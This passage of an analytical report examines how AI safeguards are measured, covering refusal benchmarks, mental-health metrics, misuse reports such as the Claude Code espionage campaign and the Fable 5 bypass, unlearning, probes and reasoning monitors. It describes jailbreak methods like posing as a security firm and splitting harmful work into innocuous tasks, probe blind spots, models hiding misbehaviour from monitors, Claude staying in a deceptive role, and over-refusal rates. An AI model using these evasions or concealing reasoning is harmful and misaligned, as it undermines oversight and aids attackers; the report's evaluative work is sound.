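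OpenAI runs these benchmarks without the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. The scores therefore measure the effect of training alone, which live measurements cannot isolate. However, OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, so a new model may outscore an older one partly because the prompts target the older model's weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the Astra card, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier models.

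Results on hard prompts can also differ from results on ordinary ones. When OpenAI simulated Sol's deployment on ordinary conversations, the rates of only two kinds of disallowed content differed significantly from GPT-5.5's. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

Astra, released in September 2026, is a more capable model in the same family as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra's results on the Production Benchmarks were equal to or better than Sol's. It also reports Astra's scores on biology prompts, again for the model without its full safeguards.

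| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmless: not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

The newer models gave far fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests. The over-refusal rate was 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.2% for Astra and 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol. The newer models also did worse on Production Chat, a cybersecurity test, where Astra scored 97.0% and GPT-6 Sol 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

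### Live conversations before and after an update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model's answers in live conversations with those of the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. In the table, a "bad answer" is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's written description of how the model should behave.

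| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in bad answers, live traffic | Fall in bad answers, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

The live comparison covers people using the complete product, which no benchmark does. But OpenAI reports how far the rates fell without giving the rates themselves, so a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% of answers or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers. It has to accept some false positives to detect enough of them.

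Besides changing the model's training, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive subject. If another model handles the hardest messages, the overall rate of bad answers can fall even if the default model's training has no effect. OpenAI attributes the self-harm result to both the new model and the additional safeguards.

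The clinicians' ratings provide a partial check. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found that the new model gave 39% fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o, an older model. That is a smaller improvement than one would expect from OpenAI's own figures. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so a further 65% reduction from the August version of GPT-5 would put the new model about 74% below GPT-4o.

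Disagreement among the clinicians could account for much of this gap. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. If each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in bad answers from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, would then be recorded as a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of about 49%.

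The clinicians also saw harder conversations, on which the model may have improved less. A less reassuring explanation is that the automated measurements were too favourable. OpenAI used the same written descriptions of good behaviour to train the model and track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the descriptions in ways that clinicians did not value. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

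In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% with the August version to 92% with the newer one. In self-harm conversations, it rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

### Taking over conversations that went badly

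Anthropic has tested whether a new model can recover from an older model's mistakes. The company had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which people had described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. Users had shared the conversations anonymously through a feedback button. Anthropic published the results in December 2025, with two other tests on suicide and self-harm. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses.

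| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models' scores on the single-message test are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, but in the real conversations Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 by 55 points. A developer who tested only single messages would have had little reason to think Opus 4.1 needed work.

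A model has difficulty taking over a conversation because it treats the earlier answers as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Anthropic cautions that the results show how well a model recovers, not how often it would respond badly in a conversation it had handled from the start. The sample is also unusual, since most people never send a conversation to the developer. As with OpenAI's benchmarks, Anthropic tested the model without its system prompt, which helps isolate the effect of training but leaves out part of the product.

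A model that recovers well in one area may not do so in another. Anthropic repeated the exercise with a broader set of old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised disagreeing with users. Some testers found Haiku's disagreement excessive, and Anthropic had deliberately reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

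Outsiders can test the complete product by posing as users. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, did this with Claude accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered a way to contact a crisis line and maintained this response when they pushed back or changed the subject. The test covered the website, the app, memory and web search. But testers playing teenagers in crisis may not write as real ones do, and the result reflects both the model's training and the product's other safeguards.

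### Weakening over long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* covered the admission alongside a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide.

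OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades, but Anthropic's experience suggests a possible reason. If a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers, each small concession makes the next one more likely.

By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from difficult, long conversations based on real situations. The company estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in these conversations. It also reported that the updated GPT-5 stayed safe for longer than the previous version when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide.

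OpenAI has since replaced fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to the model's answers and try to make it fail. The table gives the percentage of the model's messages that complied with policy, as reported in the GPT-5.6 card.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
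| GPT-5.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

In OpenAI's self-harm test with simulated users, the share of messages that violated policy rose from 2.3% with GPT-5.4 to 14.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra was 5.3%, so the problem did not affect the whole family equally. Real users would see far fewer violations, because the simulated users are adversarial and OpenAI designed the test to be difficult. Still, the increase is a reason not to treat the October 2025 improvement as permanent.

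These scores average early and late messages, so a model that failed occasionally throughout could score the same as one that failed only near the end. To measure weakening over time directly, OpenAI would have to report the violation rate at different points in the conversation, say after 10, 50 and 100 messages.

Several of OpenAI's remedies work outside the model's training. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. In May 2026, it described safety summaries, which carry signs of risk forward through a conversation and from one chat to another. They currently cover self-harm and harm to others.

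OpenAI tested Astra with a safeguard of this kind on conversations where no single message reveals the danger, and reported significant gains. Such safeguards may protect users better than training alone. They also make it harder to tell from live traffic how much the training contributes.

### Designing a field experiment

In a more convincing test, the developer would randomly assign accounts to two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training, as in Yuan and colleagues' controlled pair. Both groups would have the same classifiers, routing and crisis resources. They would use the product at the same time, so a news story or a change in the user population would affect both alike.

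The developer should assign whole accounts, rather than single messages, to each version. Otherwise one version would have to continue conversations containing the other's answers. The analysis should also include people who stop using the product, because a version that drove away people in distress would leave fewer bad conversations to count and might appear safer.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which allows a rough calculation of how large the trial would have to be. Suppose one version gives at least one dangerous answer to 5% of these people and the other to 2.5%. Each group would need about 900 such people, and so about 600,000 users for a week, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

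The operator of a widely used chatbot could run such a trial, but measuring actual harm would be much harder. If one version led to serious harm for 1 in 1,000 of these people and the other for 1 in 2,000, detecting the difference would take about 31 million users in each group for a week.

The measure of harm should not depend on grading by the model itself or by a related model with similar blind spots. Clinicians who don't know which version wrote an answer could judge it instead. If each clinician independently misjudges 15% of answers, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 6%. Having three clinicians judge one answer for each of the 1,800 people in the smaller trial would take 5,400 judgements, about three times the number of answers that OpenAI's clinicians reviewed in 2025.

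Software would still have to find the relevant conversations. It should select them using only what the user wrote before either version answered, so that the version cannot affect which conversations the clinicians see. This would miss people whose distress emerges later, who are the people most affected by weakening in long conversations. A second analysis could look for them in random samples of long conversations, although few of the sampled conversations would involve anyone at risk.

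Even a dangerous answer only indicates possible harm. Researchers could ask consenting users about their wellbeing weeks later, but the users the chatbot harmed may be the least likely to reply. When people misuse a chatbot for weapons or fraud, the harm happens outside the product, often to someone else, so a trial of this kind could count only dangerous answers.

The trial also could not ethically give any group a model without refusal training, or one that the developer already believed to be clearly less safe. Both versions would have to meet the standard for release, and the developer would have to set a rule in advance for ending the trial if one did worse. The trial could therefore measure the difference between two acceptable kinds of training, but not the total effect of refusal training.

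Some people in crisis would still receive the worse version for the sake of research, and one may object that this is unsafe. However, developers already give different versions to different people whenever they release a model in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Meanwhile, some users have the old model and others the new one, and nobody can be sure which is safer. Giving everyone the newest version at once isn't necessarily the cautious choice, since OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

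Organisations and individual subscribers use a model differently, so a staged release is not by itself an experiment. Choosing at random which subscribers get the model first would make the groups comparable and need not delay the overall release. This argument is strongest for a trial this short. It does not justify continuing the trial once one version is clearly safer, or studying people's most private conversations without their consent.

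## Incident and misuse reports as evidence

Incident and misuse reports cover some of the harm that a trial inside a chatbot would miss. They start from something that went wrong or from an attacker a developer caught. These attackers may use a product for weeks, and tests before release rarely reproduce use that long.

A well-documented report can establish that a safeguard failed at least once and how someone noticed the failure. One such case disproves a claim that the safeguard always works. Reports cannot show how often the safeguard fails or how many attempts it stopped, because they seldom include unsuccessful attempts.

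### The missing denominator

To calculate a failure rate, one divides the number of failures by the number of attempts. Misuse reports usually give some of the failures and leave out the attempts. The number of cases a developer publishes depends on four quantities:

published cases = attempts × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Suppose three developers each publish every failure they notice, and each publishes 20 in a year.

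| Developer | Attempts | Failure rate | Failures | Share noticed | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| B | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| C | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 20% | 20 |

A's safeguard fails a hundred times as often as C's, but their records look the same. If A improved its monitoring and noticed 80% of its failures, it would publish 80 cases the next year. Its safeguard would then appear four times as bad, even though it hadn't changed.

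OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The count covers only published cases, so it is weak evidence of how many networks OpenAI's safeguards stopped or missed. OpenAI also claims that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That ratio doesn't show what share of scammers' requests the model refused.

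Trends in misuse reports can reflect changes in detection as well as changes in attackers' behaviour. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For example, if low-risk and higher-risk attackers were equally common all year and Anthropic always caught half of the low-risk ones, then catching 25% of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 64% in the second would produce the same rise with no change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues also found more attackers asking for help inside networks they had already entered. This suggests a real change, but the finding comes from the same banned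 accounts, so it also depends on which attackers Anthropic detected.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

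The operators got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, but does not identify the system that flagged it.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims. The company has not published the date when the misuse began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it went undetected before the investigation. Anthropic concedes that the deception hid the group for long enough to launch its campaign.

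Detection speed matters because attacks with AI can be fast. In a later criminal case, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes a day to raise an alarm would be too late to stop such an attack, though it could still protect later victims.

Claude also hindered the spies by exaggerating its findings and inventing login details that did not work, so they had to check its results. These errors were a weakness of the model rather than a safeguard, and a more reliable model would presumably hinder attackers less.

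Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The type of request alone would probably not be enough to detect such attacks. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar range of techniques. The group differed from them mainly in having built software that let Claude carry out one step after another.

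### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Other misuse reports describe the same weakness. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and that the cyber activity it observed generally involved otherwise innocuous requests. In one case OpenAI reported, its models refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious software, and the operator asked for the software's components instead.

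Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, a safeguard stopped one request but missed another that served the same purpose.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What it did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of malicious software | nine out of ten openly malicious requests | work that the developer had split into smaller tasks |
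| Iranian surveillance units | explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | much of the surveillance software |
| Election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | material it had identified as political defamation | work on the same platform after the operator softened the wording |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | naming real people as militants | versions that cited anonymous sources |

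The nine-out-of-ten figure is unusual because it has a denominator. But it describes one attacker's most obvious requests, and the attacker still got working software. A benchmark of such requests would give Claude a score of about 90% for resistance, even though Claude substantially helped the attacker.

In one fraud case, a Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play people who did not exist. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and even a complete conversation would not have revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character.

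A developer can detect this kind of misuse only by connecting many conversations and accounts, and attackers try to prevent this. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. These keys are the credentials that companies use to connect their software to a model, so the activist's requests appeared to come from those customers. Other operators reached Claude through services that had arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data, which left investigators with less to examine.

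### When a block works and the project continues

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier stopped every exchange associated with the request, and the block prompted an investigation. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer service.

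Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then used more permissive models from other companies for biology questions that Claude would refuse. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results, which described the modifications in less alarming terms. Counting blocked requests would make the classifier look successful in this case, even though it did not stop the project.

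Safeguards that drive people to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. One researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help. In another case, employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber abilities by collecting its answers as training data. They gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they considered less well protected. This is good evidence that the safeguards deterred someone, because the investigators could see why the employees switched.

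A developer can seldom see what an attacker does with other companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, which limits what a recorded refusal can prove. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that request, but it doesn't show whether the campaign went ahead.

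### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of trusted security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It withdrew both on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had used export controls to prohibit access by any foreign national, including the company's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The Department of Commerce issued the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

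Anthropic said the government's letter did not specify its security concern. The company later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company had not mentioned in its first statement.

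Anthropic considers the bypass minor. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The safeguard still failed to block a request it was meant to block, which Anthropic attributes to the request falling within the model's wide safety margin.

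Before re-releasing Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

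The suspension is consistent with Anthropic's evidence from before the release. Government testers, private organisations and the company's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Amazon's bypass was narrow, and Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely. The government apparently acted on this one narrow failure, and more testing for universal jailbreaks would not have settled whether a narrow one was acceptable.

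Anthropic objected that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. This is plausible because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. The government's caution is also understandable, because the case for selling such a capable model rested on its safeguards, and it takes time to learn whether a bypass extends to more dangerous tasks. InfoQ quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Fable would return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. The dispute was therefore largely about how severe a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging severity.

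The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. The next technique may come from a much larger group than the original testers. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour looking for a bypass, their searches would total 10,000 hours.

Evidence since the model's return is encouraging but limited. In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit copying. However, Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the months the report covers, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it had noticed. The company now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

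Several other incidents in 2026 occurred during testing or internal use, without the public product's safeguards, so evidence from the public product did not apply to them. For example, on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### What companies choose to disclose

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, so they are useful for learning how safeguards can fail but a poor guide to how they usually fail. Guru and colleagues also selected their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The sample therefore excludes attackers Anthropic never noticed, and it probably includes too many who got further, because an account closed after one blocked request would leave little to classify.

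Companies have reasons to publicize cases that end with them banning the attackers, because these show vigilance and a case they never detected may only embarrass them. Anthropic's report also accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models, which is a commercial grievance as well as a safety concern. Anthropic had a better reason to withhold the names of the institutions and countries in its biology cases, because it does not claim that the scientists intended harm and naming them could put them at risk. Even so, outsiders cannot check those accounts.

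Admissions of failure are often more credible than claims of success, since a company has little to gain by inventing them. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic found the Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and a Kenyan political campaign after a tip from OpenAI. Its own monitoring had not yet exposed the accounts in either case.

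A company can reduce the bias by examining everything in a defined category. Anthropic did this when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. The review covered a fixed period and population, so repeating it with the same methods could show a trend. Calculating a rate would also require Anthropic to publish how many of the 35 were concerning and how its safeguards handled each one.

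### Databases and reporting duties

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news coverage, so they can include failures a developer would not volunteer. However, they mostly capture harm that journalists or victims can see. A spying operation visible only in a developer's logs would be missing until the developer disclosed it.

Comparing two independent lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 misuse campaigns, outside investigators find 10, and 4 campaigns are on both lists. The developer found 4 of the outsiders' 10, or 40%. If it found the same share of all campaigns, there were about 100, of which 54 are on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous campaigns are easier for both groups to find. The estimate is also very uncertain because only four campaigns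 are on both lists.

Laws can require developers to disclose incidents they would rather keep private. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The act's definition of such an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report a jailbreak, or even an espionage campaign, that caused no such harm. A lower threshold would produce more evidence about safeguards but also many more trivial reports.

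Voluntary arrangements can cover less serious failures. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. The government would learn more than it does from public reports, but the company would still decide what counts as significant.

The content of a report matters as much as the duty to file it. If each report gave the dates when the misuse began and when somebody noticed it, researchers could calculate how long detection typically takes. They cannot calculate the detection time for the 2025 espionage campaign. Developers could also state who noticed the misuse, which safeguards were active, and how many of the attacker's requests those safeguards blocked. These figures would leave out undetected attackers, but they would show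 how far the known ones got before a safeguard stopped them.

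## How far other safety techniques have been tested

Misuse reports mostly describe failures of refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring, but developers use many other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 17 kinds, from filtered training data to watermarks, and concludes that some are better proven in real-world use than others. Almost all leading developers use adversarial training. In production systems, developers have made little use of interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or formal verification (attempts to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition).

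Wide use of a technique is weak evidence that it works well. Adversarial training is nearly universal, yet one crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The list of 17 also includes several techniques described as effective, with no indication of whether the evidence came from a laboratory or a product.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues partly blamed the pace of development for the lack of realistic tests. This explains some gaps in testing better than others. A detector that reads one model's internal state has to be retrained and retested for the next model, whereas a developer can use the same watermark or account monitoring with several successive models.

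### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, the first stage of training, so that the model never learns it. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but what they filter may differ from what researchers test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Developers of biology models have gone further. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

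Filtering is attractive for open-weight models because its effects can survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medical knowledge in place of weapons knowledge. They combined filtering with a second method, which repeatedly adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with one billion parameters, this took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

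A factor of 20 may still be a small obstacle. Suppose an attacker needs 10 million tokens of text after filtering alone, and therefore 200 million against the combined method. A common estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>

One modern AI chip can do this in about an hour. The same chip would take three or four days for a model with 100 billion parameters, which a determined group could afford. Finding the text may be harder, because good instructions for weapons are scarce, although medical papers are public.

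The test closest to a real release was of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI used some of the available defences against tampering, and that versions it deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This result cannot show how much filtering contributed, because the models might not have been capable enough to reach the thresholds even without it.

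Filtering also cannot keep out material that a user pastes into a conversation or that the model finds through a web search. A test of a complete product would have to give the model its usual tools and count how often it used them to find the information that had been filtered out.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model already has. It costs much less than filtering because a developer can apply it without repeating pretraining, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

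The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Lucki and colleagues on a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge. Those examples could not have taught the model the hazardous material, so the model must have retained it. Lucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge.

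*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a test of several well-known methods against an attacker who fine-tunes on relevant biological text. None prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates, the settings that control how much each example changes the model. A developer who tried only one learning rate could easily have thought a defence was strong when the attack was just badly tuned. However, the inventors of some of these methods had never claimed that their methods would resist such an attack, and the researchers tested only methods with publicly available models.

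Standard benchmarks can miss both dangerous knowledge that unlearning has only hidden and damage to useful knowledge. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), they use questions on subjects far from the dangerous one to test whether a model has kept its general abilities. A model that had unlearned how to make a virus more transmissible might also have lost knowledge of how vaccines work, yet still score well on law and history.

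These failures matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Users of a hosted chatbot usually cannot change its weights, so unlearning might work better there than the laboratory results suggest, although users can still try to extract the knowledge with jailbreaks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists durable unlearning, and tests to confirm it, as unsolved research problems.

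### Detectors of internal state

Interpretability has at least one use in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in versions of Gemini available to users. They work on the same principle as the probe in Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

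The researchers found that simple probes failed on very long prompts. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of attacks buried in large amounts of computer code. If 100 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, averaging shrinks their effect by a factor of 9,000. The improved probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

score = max over *t* of (weighted average of tokens *t* − 9 to *t*)

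The table compares the improved probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model that the researchers instructed to judge the same requests.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests, wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Plain attacks, missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
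| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised as stories, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe does about as well as the language model on plain attacks and costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. It is weaker against attacks disguised as stories. Another model wrote these stories without feedback on whether the probe had caught them, so an attacker who could see the result and try again might succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

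The paper's overall error score for this probe is only 2.64% because the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a product where attacks are rare, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the probe would stop a determined attacker.

These results come from stored test sets. The ordinary requests came from real use of Google's products, with personal details removed, while experts or models wrote the attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would interrupt 7,000 of every million coding requests if it blocked everything it flagged, so Kramár and colleagues recommend adding a second check, as Anthropic did. In their tests, sending about 8% of requests to a larger model gave a lower error score than using either the probe or the larger model alone, although the margins of error were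 wide.

A probe can recognise a pattern without anyone understanding how the model works, so its success does not validate more ambitious kinds of interpretability. Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic began examining models' internal states in 2025 to study their situational awareness. They add that such methods are uncommon and have not been shown to work as well as other kinds of evaluation. Formal verification is further from use, because current proofs do not scale to large models and hold only if conditions in use match those in the test.

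### Written reasoning

A second model can search a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful plans. OpenAI ran such monitors on real ChatGPT conversations when it measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, but they could detect only what the model wrote down. Monitoring can still reveal harm that is not apparent from the answer. In the dating-app fraud, Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but not in its replies.

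The main danger is that training may teach a model to hide evidence of misbehavior from the monitor. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models that received feedback on their reasoning learned to leave out the suspicious steps but still misbehaved. To keep the monitor useful, a developer therefore has to avoid training the model to pass the monitor's checks.

To measure what a monitor misses, a developer needs cases in which it already knows that the model misbehaved. Calculator hacking would be a good candidate, because the developer can identify it from records of the model's tool use without relying on the monitor. The developer could collect 1,000 such cases, give the monitor only the written reasoning, and count how many it caught. This would be a fair test for one common and relatively harmless behaviour, but a model that was deliberately deceiving its developer might be much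 harder to catch.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text, images or sound that lets a detector recognise them later. Watermarks can help investigators trace harmful content, but they do not stop anyone from making it. Companies already use them in products, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies, credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarks.

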